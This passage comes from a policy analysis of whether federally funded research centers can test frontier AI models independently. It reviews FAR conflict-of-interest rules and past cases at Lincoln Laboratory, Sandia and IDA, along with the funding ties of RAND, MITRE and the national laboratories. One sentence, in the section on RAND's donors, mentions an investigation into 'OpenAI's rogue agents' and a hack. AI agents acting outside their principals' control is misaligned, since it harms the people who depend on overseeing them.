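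GAO concluded that the team "cannot be said to have definitively proved or disproved" TRW's claim. The team never processed the raw sensor data. Boeing processed the signals, TRW processed them further, and the team ran the result through software it had written to imitate key parts of TRW's. Those signals were about one-third of what the sensor had collected. To work out what each object should look like, the team used 200 of the 1,000 simulations TRW had run. A team member replied that Schwartz had never alleged tampering with the raw data. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the team checked TRW's analysis using TRW's inputs, which it had not verified.

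GAO also asked how the program office knew the team was independent, and officials said they had relied on the centers' duties under the FAR and their sponsoring agreements. The team's director said its reviews report the technical truth whatever the program office might want to hear, and Justice Department officials saw no reason to doubt its objectivity. But officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society called the members "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program, and thought a panel on a contentious issue should include both supporters and critics.

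The program official who had requested the review replied that he wanted people who already understood the subject and could finish quickly. He expected the review to take one or two months, but it took about eight. AI testing would involve a similar trade-off, since the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies or agencies with something at stake.

The best evidence of the sponsor's influence came out later, in a Defense Department report, *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007). In 1998 the director of the missile-defense organization had described the review's scope as "narrowly defined to provide confidence" to the program's manager that the interceptor would perform as required. The criminal investigator needed to know whether TRW had misled the government. The team could do honest work on the question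 it received without answering this more important one.

### Who could check the team

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, alleged in 2000 that the analysis of the flight test was fraudulent, and later extended the charge to the team's report. Because MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, the university had to respond. Government Executive's *University investigates possible missile defense study cover-up* (2003) reports that Postol called the affair potentially the most serious fraud seen at a great American university. Postol told MIT that he was not accusing the team of misconduct, and that his complaint was about the report's scientific conclusions and the laboratory's management.

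GAO had access to documents but could not settle the matter. It lacked the engineers and computers to rerun TRW's analysis, and it did not repeat the team's work. The program office took about four months to release key documents. According to Godfrey, one of GAO's investigators later alleged that GAO had suppressed evidence of misconduct, and GAO's management denied the allegation.

MIT got less far. In 2002 a professor there conducted a preliminary inquiry and recommended a full investigation. The following year the Missile Defense Agency decided that MIT's inquiry report contained classified information. The agency refused to let the three outside investigators MIT had recruited read either that report or the FFRDC team's report. In *Provost Responds to Professor Postol's Allegations*, Brown (2005), then MIT's provost, wrote that MIT could not even identify the questions to investigate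 without these documents. A later account in The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, faulted the university's president for telling a senator that the inquiry report was full of classified information without mentioning that its findings were unclassified.

Schwartz's lawsuit ended in dismissal, partly because the Defense Department invoked the state secrets privilege to withhold classified documents.

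No investigator had full access until 2006, when the Defense Department, at MIT's urging, appointed Brendan Godfrey. Godfrey directed the Air Force's office for scientific research, so he worked for the department that had commissioned the review. Over nine months he and his adviser, Norman Augustine, interviewed nearly 50 people and read more than 160 documents. Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, disclosed past involvement with several of the organizations concerned. He observed that anyone who knows a narrow field with only one customer will probably have such ties.

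Godfrey found no research misconduct, which is defined as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. MIT then cleared both Lincoln Laboratory scientists, according to MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges*. The authors told Godfrey that nobody had pressured them to reach a particular conclusion.

His criticisms were still substantial. He thought the sensor's cooling failure and electrical noise were too important for the team's report to omit, and he called one sentence praising the software "overly generous." He also said the team could have analyzed seven more seconds of useful data, in which the software still chose the mock warhead but gave one decoy a much higher probability than before. The authors replied that the report was for about 10 people and that those involved in the test already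 knew about the sensor. Leaving out what those readers knew would be reasonable if the report were only for them, but the Justice Department also used it in deciding whether to pursue a fraud case.

Secrecy also misled the critic. Postol had insisted that the flight data contained no oscillating signal of the kind the team described, but Godfrey found that they did. Postol could not have seen the signal because he was working from a censored copy whose graphs had no scales.

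The record doesn't show that FFRDC scientists lied for their sponsor, but for eight years the public could not tell an honest, narrow review from a dishonest one.

An AI test could repeat most of this, since Liu's plan also relies on classified reports. The center would at least run the model itself, so it would not depend, as the team did, on data the contractor had processed. The sponsor would still write the task order, and a narrow one could leave out the most important ability.

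### Sandia's campaign to keep its contract

Sandia National Laboratories, part of the nuclear weapons complex, shows how much an operator can care about renewing its contract. Sandia Corporation, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, ran the laboratory under a contract worth about $2.4 billion a year that was due to expire in 2012. In 2009 the laboratory formed a team to win an extension without competition, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014).

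The team sought seven more years, with the possibility of another 12. It listed people who could influence the decision and used three consultants, one of whom advised lobbying Congress aggressively while keeping a low profile. If the extension failed, the laboratory would help Lockheed Martin win the competition, partly by trying to influence the criteria for judging bids. Sandia and Lockheed Martin officials later met the head of the agency that sponsored the laboratory. As best the inspector general could determine, taxpayers paid for the effort through the contract.

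In its defense, Sandia argued that section 35.017 allowed a center to prepare to show its sponsor that it was meeting the sponsor's needs. But in 2004 its own lawyers had noted the duty of objectivity and warned that neither the laboratory nor its sponsor could tolerate "even the suspicion" that the laboratory was helping its parent compete at the contract's expense. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General called the use of federal money "inexplicable and unjustified."

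In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle allegations that it had broken the False Claims Act and the Byrd Amendment, which bars the use of federal funds for lobbying. It admitted no liability, according to the Justice Department's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015). Courthouse News reported that the company conceded it had "acted too early and too independently" in planning for a contract extension. The payment was about 0.2 percent of one year's contract value.

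The Sandia case weakens the claim that a long relationship frees an operator from worrying about its next contract. Sandia had run the laboratory for 16 years, and it began campaigning to keep the contract three years before it expired. An operator that works so hard to win over its sponsor has a reason to avoid angering it. However, nobody alleged that Sandia had altered a research result, and a nonprofit operator would have no corporate parent hoping to profit.

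### When the sponsor wants the model released

Suppose the Defense Department asks a center to test a new model's hacking ability. The center finds that the model can break into hospital networks without human help and that its developer cannot reliably prevent this. The department wants the model released anyway, because its leaders fear falling behind foreign rivals and the White House has already praised the launch.

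To be objective, the center must report what it found and not change the result to suit the department. Its costs are covered whatever it reports, and the developer has no power over it. If the scientists refuse to change the result, the department will have an accurate report on file.

The department has several ways around that report. It could have limited the task order to certain kinds of attack, so that the hospital result fell outside the scope. It could ask for more tests until the release date passes, or ask a second center a narrower question. It could also accept the finding and release the model anyway, because under the rules a center advises and the government decides. Nothing in section 35.017 requires the department to explain itself or lets the center tell the public. With the report classified, the developer could truthfully announce that an independent federal center had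 tested its model.

Congress, GAO or an inspector general could still ask for the report. GAO's experience with the missile-defense documents suggests that getting it could take months, while releasing a model takes a day. Although the FAR requires neither measure, a sponsoring agreement could provide a stronger check by requiring the center to publish an unclassified verdict by a fixed date, or by naming a second sponsor to receive every finding.

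Developers also have reason to worry about the opposite case. If political leaders were hostile to a company, a sponsor could press a center to conclude that the company's harmless model is dangerous, or could keep ordering tests while a competitor's model went on sale. The center would have the same duty to resist, but section 35.017 would not give the company a right to see the report.

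## Organizational conflicts of interest: what the rule forbids

A center could stand up to its sponsor and still treat developers unfairly if the university or company that runs it takes money from one of them. The argument's second premise is that the center's other ties do not bias it. Section 35.017 of the FAR, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, seems to guarantee this by requiring a center "to be free from organizational conflicts of interest" with no listed exceptions, but it does not explain what counts as a conflict. Sponsors have to take the meaning from rules the government wrote for ordinary contractors and from decades of disputes over those rules.

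### Three kinds of conflict

The FAR's general definition covers any outside activity or relationship that might bias an organization's work or give it an unfair advantage. The detailed rules have barely changed since the 1960s, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* (2025), so much of the guidance comes from bid protests. GAO or the Court of Federal Claims decides these complaints, which usually come from companies that lost a federal contract. An earlier DoD proposal for its own rules traces the standard kinds of conflict to a July 1995 protest decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*.

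The Defense Department (DoD), the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA, which together issue the FAR, have proposed a rule that defines the same three kinds of conflict more clearly. The rule, *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), has not taken effect.

*Impaired objectivity* means that an organization or its affiliate has, or may have, an interest that gives it a reason to offer the government less than impartial advice. A center would have this conflict if its parent university owned shares in a developer whose model the center was testing, because the university would gain from a favorable report even if nobody at the center considered the shares.

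A *biased ground rules* conflict arises when an organization, while working on one government contract, influences the requirements or selection criteria for another. It could then bias the later competition in its own favor, perhaps unintentionally. For example, the Defense Department might ask a center to write the benchmark that AI systems must pass before the department will buy them. If a subsidiary of the center's parent then offered a system, the parent would have helped set the test for its own product.

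*Unequal access to information* means that an organization has information from the government that would help it win a contract and that its rivals lack. A center that had tested several developers' unreleased models would know each model's weaknesses. Its parent could then use that knowledge in a bid for a contract to protect federal agencies' AI systems. The 2025 definition counts only information that the government provided, including through work on another government contract. A developer's secrets would probably qualify if the center received them under its sponsor's task order, but this is less clear if the developer had hired the center directly.

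A center that writes a benchmark and then grades models against it is harder to classify. This counts as biased ground rules only if the benchmark also shapes a contract that the center or an affiliate could win. Even without such a contract, the center's objectivity could be impaired, because it would have a reason to defend its own questions when a developer complained about them. Liu's plan mostly avoids this problem by having agencies write the benchmarks. The NSA would keep both roles, but the rules on contractors' conflicts don't apply to it because it is an agency.

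Two of the three kinds of conflict concern competition for federal contracts, because the rules exist mainly to protect the government as a buyer. In a safety test, the government may not be buying anything. FAR subpart 9.5, *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026), for example, bars a contractor from evaluating its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. A developer that volunteers a model for testing under Executive Order 14409 is not offering to sell the government anything, so this rule doesn't cover the test.

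One of the subpart's examples is much closer to AI testing. A contractor helps a regulatory agency build a system for evaluating license applications, and then helps process them. The agency should prohibit that contractor from consulting for any of the applicants during the work and for a reasonable period afterward. With "developers" in place of "applicants," this is a sensible rule for an AI testing center. But it is only an example, and it covers consulting without mentioning donations, research grants or shares.

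### What ordinary contractors may do about a conflict

Subpart 9.5 requires the contracting officer to look for conflicts as early as possible and to "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the significant ones before awarding a contract. It doesn't define those three verbs. It suggests that the usual remedy is a restriction on the contractor's future work, which must end on a set date or after some identifiable event.

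Meta owns a stake in Scale, a data company that works with CAISI. If CAISI wanted to hire Scale under a FAR contract to test frontier models, including Meta's, the contracting officer could send Meta's models to another tester, have a second organization check Scale's results, or require Scale to keep Meta's representatives away from the testing. When a conflict is significant, the officer must submit a written analysis and a recommended solution to the chief of the contracting office before inviting bids.

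The procedure favors awarding the contract. The officer must award it to the winning bidder unless a conflict exists that cannot be avoided or mitigated. Before withholding the award, the officer must explain the reasons and let the company respond. Under the subpart, officers should also avoid unnecessary delays and excessive paperwork, and they must document their judgment only when a substantive issue exists.

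If no solution works, the agency can still waive the rules. The agency head or a designee must find that applying them would not be in the government's interest, and the written request must state how serious the conflict is. The agency head can't delegate this power below the head of a contracting activity, the official in charge of a major purchasing office. The waiver goes into the contract file, but Subpart 9.5 does not require the agency to publish it or to tell anyone the conflict might harm.

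These rules are reasonable for government purchasing, because an agency may have only a few expert suppliers to choose from and bears much of the harm if one of them gives slanted advice. In AI testing, though, an agency could accept a conflict that would harm a competing developer or the public.

### Whether "free from" is stricter

Read literally, the duty on FFRDCs is much stricter than this. Section 35.017 does not mention mitigation or waiver, and the waiver in subpart 9.5 covers only that subpart's rules. The FAR's definition of a conflict also includes relationships that only might impair objectivity. A literal reading would therefore disqualify almost any large research university, since nearly all of them have donors, research partners or investments in the technology industry.

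The rest of the FAR makes the literal reading hard to accept. Section 35.017 allows industrial firms to operate centers, as Lockheed Martin did at Sandia, so the drafters must have expected some parents to have other business. Subpart 9.5 also applies to nonprofits, including those created with government money, so a center's contract falls under the ordinary rules too. A more plausible reading is that a center must have no *unresolved* conflicts, and that separating it from its parent is one way to resolve them. That would make the standard much closer to the ordinary one than it sounds.

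Section 35.017-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a sponsor to make sure, before setting up a center, that the center will have an autonomous operator or be an "identifiably separate operating unit" of its parent. The contract or agreement must also forbid such conflicts and oblige the center to keep its primary sponsor fully informed about what it does "(as an FFRDC)." The parenthesis seems to limit disclosure to the center's own business. This matters for AI testing because a university that operates a center could then comply without telling the sponsor which AI companies fund its other laboratories.

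The sponsor decides whether a center meets the standard, and the rule for FFRDCs may be weaker in practice than the rule for other contractors. When an agency overlooks an ordinary contractor's conflict, a losing bidder has a motive to find it and can protest to GAO, which developed its categories of conflicts by deciding such protests. A developer whose model has failed a center's test isn't a bidder, so it can't file a bid protest over the center's ties to a competitor. A losing bidder for the contract to run the center might protest, but as of 2008 the Defense Department awarded these contracts without competition, so there were no losing bidders.

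Suppose a university runs a center for the Defense Department, and a frontier developer gives the university's computer science department $20 million for a new institute. The center has its own building and staff and receives none of the money. The Defense Department then asks the center to test the donor's model and a competitor's, and the donor's model does better.

Even if the scientists did honest work, the university's president would like another $20 million, and the center's director reports to the university. Under the FAR, the sponsor could decide that the separate building and staff were enough. It might never consider the question, because the gift was not part of the center's own affairs. Neither the competitor nor the public would have a right to learn about the gift or challenge the decision.

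A careful sponsor could ask about the gift, since section 35.017 gives it broad authority over the center, and could send the test elsewhere. Nothing here proves that sponsors are lax, but a developer has to rely on the sponsor to be careful. The sponsor would be deciding whether its own center was fit to do a job that the sponsor wanted done.

### The Defense Department's own rules

The Defense Department's supplement to the FAR is stricter in places, but mostly for organizations other than FFRDCs. The current text took effect on February 17, 2026, under *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*, which uses the department's newer name, the Department of War. For major weapons programs, agencies must get systems engineering advice from FFRDCs or from "other sources independent of" the main contractor. The rule thus treats a center's legal status as evidence of its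 independence, as the missile-defense officials did in the 1990s.

The supplement is stricter for anyone else who gives such advice. A company that provides systems engineering and technical assistance for a weapons program may not help to develop or build the weapon as a contractor or major subcontractor, and neither may any of its affiliates. Officials cannot waive this ban, but the head of a contracting activity can make an exception if the department needs the company's expertise and an agreed plan would keep its advice objective. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a testing center's parent and sister companies from helping to build the models it tests. The existing rule covers only major defense acquisition programs, so it does not apply to a commercial model that a developer volunteers for testing.

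Congress ordered a second special rule, on consulting. To receive certain consulting contracts from the department, a firm must either certify that neither it nor its affiliates consult for listed foreign entities, including the Chinese government, or have a mitigation plan that outside officials can audit. If a senior official waives this requirement, the department must notify the House and Senate armed services committees within 30 days, naming the foreign entity and justifying the waiver.

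That is a better model for AI testing than anything in subpart 9.5, because it names the clients of concern in advance and sends each waiver outside the department. But the list covers only foreign entities, so ties to an American AI developer would not trigger the rule. In contrast, the supplement's general policy on weapons programs directs contracting offices to preserve the department's access to expert contractors and to avoid across-the-board restrictions unless the rules require them.

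The department also has a separate conflict-of-interest policy for its centers, but its 2007 changes to that policy dealt with the financial interests of individual staff. Those interests also matter, but the law treats them separately from organizational conflicts.

### Personal conflicts

An organizational conflict of interest belongs to an institution rather than to an individual who works there. An evaluator who owns stock in a developer, is married to one of its executives or hopes to work there next year has a personal conflict. A center whose parent takes a developer's money has an organizational conflict, even if none of its evaluators has a personal one.

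A center can usually deal with a personal conflict by taking the evaluator off the test or requiring the evaluator to sell the stock. An organizational conflict is harder to deal with because the center can't take its own parent off the test, and replacing the staff would accomplish little if the replacements also worked for the university.

The FAR covers organizational conflicts of interest in Part 9, and personal conflicts and other improper business practices in Part 3. Among other steps, Part 3 requires contractors to forbid "covered" employees to use nonpublic information for personal gain and to get each of them to sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* (2025). In June 2026, the FAR Council published a proposed rewrite of Part 3 that keeps the conflict-of-interest rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed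 RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026).

These duties may not apply to an AI evaluator, because "covered" employees are those who help an agency with purchasing, for example by drafting requirements or judging bids. Someone who tests whether a volunteered model can hack a hospital does neither. The sponsor's policy or the center's contract would have to impose the duties instead. This gap is easier to fix than an organizational conflict, because the Defense Department's centers already have to collect financial statements from key staff.

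Personal conflicts in AI testing are most likely to arise when people move between employers, because few people know how to test frontier models. Many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer, and many will expect to again. A center that refused to hire any of them would avoid these conflicts, but its tests would be weaker. It would do better to disclose past employment and keep staff off tests of their former employers' models for a few years.

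### The stalled reform

The government has been trying to modernize the rules on organizational conflicts since at least 2011, when it proposed a rewrite that it withdrew in March 2021. Congress then passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which became law on December 27, 2022. The Act gave the FAR Council 18 months to write definitions of the three kinds of conflict, examples involving contractors' private and foreign relationships, and standard clauses that agencies could adapt.

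The council missed that deadline, and published the proposed rule on January 15, 2025. The most useful part for AI testing is its treatment of private clients. Under the proposal, a contractor would probably have a conflict if it:

- advised a regulator while working for a company that the regulator oversees, especially if the same employees did both jobs;
- helped an agency write policies that might later govern the contractor or an affiliate;
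- worked for an agency on some issue while also working for others with a competing interest in that issue.

The proposal would also make these relationships easier to find. When a contract involved advice, policymaking or national security, the contracting officer would have to name the clients or industries that could present a conflict. Bidders would have to disclose their ties to them, and the winner would have to report any newly discovered conflict within five days. If the sponsor in the university example had named frontier AI developers as a relevant industry, the $20 million gift would have been much harder to miss. The proposed definition also covers an organization's affiliates. DoD, GSA and NASA caution that an information barrier may not be enough when the conflict comes from an affiliate, so the center's separate building would not by itself have ruled out a conflict.

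But the proposal would also loosen the rules in a way that is poorly suited to AI testing. A contracting officer could accept some or all of the risk from impaired objectivity if the risk was manageable and the benefits of using the contractor outweighed it, but could never accept the risk of an unfair competitive advantage this way. Those priorities make sense for ordinary purchasing, because the agency that receives slanted advice can decide how much of it to tolerate. In a safety test, however, impaired objectivity is the conflict that matters most, and people outside the agency bear the consequences.

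The proposal also sets a high standard of evidence for excluding a contractor. Officers should not disqualify a bidder on "mere innuendo and supposition," or because it could in theory act in bad faith. This protects honest companies from rivals' false accusations. However, the public rarely has hard facts about a tester, and the appearance of a conflict can be enough to make people doubt its findings.

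The 2025 overhaul of the FAR left the proposal out. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI and might sponsor a new AI laboratory, adopted the overhaul text in a memorandum titled *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*. In it, Bradley, the department's senior procurement executive, wrote that the new Part 3 does not implement the proposal and that "subsequent policy" would address the subject. Confusingly, the memorandum also lists the 2022 Act among the laws that the new Part 9 retains.

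On July 20, 2026, four senators from both parties wrote to the head of the White House office for procurement policy that the rulemaking under the Act was still incomplete two years after the deadline. They asked for a timeline (Peters, Grassley and colleagues 2026).

As of early December 2026, the old rules still apply. The Defense Department's February text refers officers to FAR subpart 9.5, including its waiver. In September the FAR Council proposed a new version of Part 9, in the same batch as the proposed rules on FFRDCs. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* notes that some of the overhaul's proposals have absorbed other pending rules, so the conflicts rule could be issued as part of an overhaul rule or separately. Wiley's guide lists no final rule of either kind.

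A sponsor could put the proposal's disclosure duties into a center's contract now and apply them to the parent organization as well, because Subpart 9.5 already calls for contracting officers to write their own clauses. The sponsor could name every frontier developer as a relevant client and show each one the disclosures before that developer hands over a model. It could also promise to tell the developers and Congress whenever it waives a conflict. Without such terms, a developer that wants to know about a center's ties will have to investigate the operator on its own.

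## The centers' parents, funders and AI partners

A developer that investigated the operators would find ties to its competitors. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, and in March 2025 OpenAI named MIT among 15 institutions that would share $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models. RAND, a nonprofit research organization that runs four FFRDCs, has accepted tens of millions of dollars from a foundation whose main backer was an early investor in Anthropic. The FAR does not forbid either arrangement.

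### Money that the rules allow

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) imposes duties on the center, but its parent can have almost any other business. For example, the FAR's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025) makes an exception that lets a parent bid for federal contracts closed to its center. Few universities or companies would agree to run a center without this exception, because they would have to give up their other federal contracts.

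The exception covers only bidding, so a parent's deal with a developer could still create a conflict for the center. But the FAR doesn't forbid such a deal, and the sponsor has to find out about it and decide whether the center is separate enough from the people who made the deal.

A developer can also pay a center directly if the sponsor allows it, though Liu claims in an October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists that FFRDCs "cannot be funded by" the companies whose models they might assess.

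The Federal Acquisition Regulation contains no such ban. Under its codified text, an agreement may permit work for nonsponsors outside the government, including for-profit organizations. *Using an FFRDC*, a section of the regulation, requires the work to fall within the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. Testing a model for its developer would easily qualify at a center that already tested models for its sponsor.

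Liu's claim is therefore true of a center only if that center's agreement makes it true. The proposal's more modest claim, that the centers don't *rely* on developers' money, is probably right. Liu's budget implies a price of $1 million to $3 million per evaluation, which is only 1 or 2 percent of the Software Engineering Institute's annual budget, though the team that ran the test would depend on the payment much more than the institute would.

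A sponsor could make the stronger claim true by barring the center from accepting money, computing credits or free software from any frontier developer. Some developers might welcome the change. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but added that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

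### Dennis Blair and the F-22

The Institute for Defense Analyses is a nonprofit that runs three FFRDCs, including one of the four that Liu would use as testers. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, became its president in November 2003. He also sat on the boards of two companies that made parts for the F-22 fighter jet. EDO made the launchers that carry and fire missiles from the jet's internal bays, and Tyco made small electronic components.

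While Blair was president, the institute did two studies of the F-22 for the Defense Department. One, finished in August 2005, estimated what the jet would cost. The other, finished in May 2006, found that buying 60 jets under a single three-year contract would save about $225 million compared with buying them a year at a time. By law, the Air Force could sign a multiyear contract only if it would produce "substantial savings," and the Air Force relied entirely on the institute's figures to meet that test.

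The Washington Post reported on Blair's ties to EDO in July 2006. *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, counted his shares and stock options at 31,787. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the situation "extremely, extremely disturbing," according to Government Executive's *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted* (2006). Warner and two colleagues asked for an investigation.

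The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) concluded that Blair had violated the institute's standards. The institute's handbook told employees to withdraw from any work related to companies in which they had a financial interest. As president, Blair could influence every study, and he had joined a senior review group for the cost estimate.

The inspector general also concluded that this did not affect either study. Six analysts who had worked on both testified that Blair gave them no direction. They said nobody had changed the savings figures in the 2006 study, which matched their work papers. EDO's contract for the launchers was worth less than 3 percent of its 2005 sales, and its share price fell in the months after the institute delivered the study.

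The conclusion seems sound. The analysts had worked under Blair and might have hesitated to accuse him, but their testimony was unanimous and he had little to gain. The investigation also found that the Defense Department had formally decided on the multiyear purchase in December 2005, more than a month before it asked the institute to compare the costs. The sponsor was therefore already committed to a plan that depended on a favorable answer, which is a separate reason to worry about the study, although the analysts said nobody had influenced the report.

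The institute had conflict-of-interest rules, and its agreement with the Defense Department called for a "written, rigorous" system covering the whole organization. Blair had disclosed both board seats every year. But the institute's general counsel sent her summary of the trustees' disclosures to the chairman of the trustees and to Blair, the president. When Blair was hired as president, he had agreed with the trustees' search committee to stay out of studies that concerned EDO. He later decided on his own that the F-22 cost estimate didn't require him to withdraw.

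Blair told the investigators that he had not withdrawn because the estimate was a rather mechanical exercise, EDO was only a subcontractor with a small stake, and he felt responsible for the study's quality since Congress had requested it. Each reason is plausible, but Blair was judging his own conflict of interest. He understood the rule, since he had withdrawn from a study of equipment for jamming roadside bombs in December 2005 because EDO and a Tyco subsidiary made such equipment.

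The inspector general called the institute's oversight "insufficient" to catch or correct the failure and noted that the institute was strengthening its ethics program. Blair left the EDO board, gave his shares to charity, gave up his options and resigned as president in September 2006. The Defense Department tightened its policy for the centers four months later.

Blair's conflict was technically personal, because the shares were his and not the institute's. But a center can't resolve its president's conflict by moving one analyst to another project, so the result looks much like the organizational conflict called impaired objectivity. If a university president or trustee joined the board of an AI developer, the university's testing center would have the same problem. Annual disclosure would help only if the forms went to someone outside the operator, such as the sponsor, who could order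 the person to withdraw.

### RAND and its donors

RAND's centers do studies for defense and homeland security agencies and aren't among Liu's four candidates. But RAND already tests frontier models through other divisions. Its Canary project with METR develops evaluations that developers can use to check models for dangerous capabilities before release. The Audacious Project, a philanthropic program housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, of which about $17 million went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

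RAND received $2.9 million directly from private-sector clients, including Microsoft's Dutch arm, in fiscal 2025. That was 0.6 percent of the $469.7 million in revenue listed in RAND's *How We're Funded*. Contributions and foundations supplied about $91 million, or 19 percent, and RAND's most significant ties to AI come through this funding.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. It added $2.5 million in 2024 and later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025.

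These gifts come to $27 million, but the full total is higher. Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy's founders set up, gave RAND $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, according to a tally of tax filings in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*. That was nearly four-fifths of the grants to RAND that Grantable found from 2020 to 2024.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend each of the five gifts at his own discretion. This is better than funding tied to a particular study, because the donor doesn't choose the question. But it also gives him a reason to keep one donor happy.

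Most of the donor's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy About* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times passage that expected his stake to be worth billions as Anthropic prepared to go public in November 2026. Moskovitz also gave money to OpenAI early on, then fell out with its leaders.

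The link to Anthropic may grow stronger. Anthropic's employees have said they will give away billions, and Coefficient Giving could receive a significant part of it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. But Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

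If RAND tested an OpenAI model and found it dangerous, OpenAI could point out that RAND's biggest AI donor had made a fortune from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Under the FAR, this would be a weak claim of impaired objectivity, because RAND itself gains nothing when Anthropic's shares rise. A sponsor could reasonably decide that the link was too remote to matter.

A bias toward finding danger in every company's model is more likely. Coefficient Giving has funded work on the risks of advanced AI for about a decade, and Moskovitz has publicly worried that even Anthropic is moving too fast. It isn't clear that either would welcome a report that a model was harmless. Still, worry about AI isn't a financial conflict, and a rule excluding everyone who shares it would leave only testers who aren't worried.

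RAND's critics have focused on its influence over policy. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee accused RAND of "close ties to influential Big Tech companies" that benefited from President Biden's executive order on AI, which RAND had helped draft. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but the letter cited a Politico report that RAND's staff had supplied substantial written drafts. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny had used a little-known law to hire staff for the Biden White House who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor.

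These accusations concern RAND's advice to the government and don't show that it slanted any test. If RAND helped write a policy and then tested models under it, that would be a "biased ground rules" conflict only if RAND could win a contract its advice had shaped.

RAND says its research is free of "commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" whoever pays for it. A stronger safeguard is its public list of clients and donors who gave at least $100,000, which includes Coefficient Giving and Microsoft. The FAR doesn't require such a list. But the list doesn't show how much each donor gave, so readers can't tell how much RAND depends on each one.

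One argument for FFRDCs is that their budgets, though subject to political risk, don't rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face hack on OpenAI's premises, had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warned that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of AI companies, so a crash in their shares would also cut the budget for checking them. Berger answered that philanthropy can act before governments do.

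### MITRE's paying customers

MITRE, which runs another of Liu's candidates, has tested products outside its centers for the companies that make them. MITRE Engenuity, a nonprofit arm launched in 2019, charged cybersecurity companies to test their products against simulated attacks modeled on known hacking groups. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, took part in several rounds of these tests.

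This was ordinary business for a parent organization, and MITRE stresses that it has no shareholders and sells no commercial products. But if its defense center tested an OpenAI model while Microsoft was paying another part of MITRE, the center could have an impaired objectivity conflict. The government would have to ask how much Microsoft paid and whether the center's managers had any responsibility for that income.

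MITRE's main safeguard in the product tests was to publish detailed results without scores or rankings. That left it little room to favor a paying customer, although the companies were free to advertise whichever results suited them. An AI testing center couldn't copy this approach completely because, under Liu's plan, it would have to decide whether a model "exceeds threshold," and the developer would have a strong financial interest in the answer.

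The operators also do business with one another. RAND's list of clients for fiscal 2025 includes MITRE, so a sponsor that wants either one to check the other's work should first ask about contracts between them.

### Laboratories that use the models

The Energy Department's laboratories have a more direct tie to developers, because their own scientists use the models. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply its reasoning models to the national laboratories. It also agreed to work with Microsoft to install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists there and at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In July, Anthropic announced that Livermore was making Claude available to about 10,000 staff. In December, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, for its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research with AI.

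The laboratories have also helped test models for safety. In 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how scientists could use OpenAI's models safely in biology laboratories. Anthropic worked with the department's nuclear security agency to learn what Claude might reveal about nuclear weapons, and by August 2025 they had developed an automated filter for dangerous nuclear conversations.

Reliance on a model could bias a laboratory even if the developer never paid it. A bad finding that delayed the next version would set back a scientist who had built a year's work around Claude. The finding would also embarrass managers who had just recommended the model to thousands of colleagues. The developer could offer discounts, early access and help from its engineers, and become less generous after a harsh report. These pressures fit the FAR's idea of impaired objectivity.

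People who use a tool every day learn where it fails, and a nuclear weapons laboratory has a strong interest in knowing whether its own software leaks secrets or gives wrong answers. But that interest mostly covers harm to the laboratory itself. The laboratory has less reason of its own to look for evidence that the public version of a model would help a stranger hack a power company.

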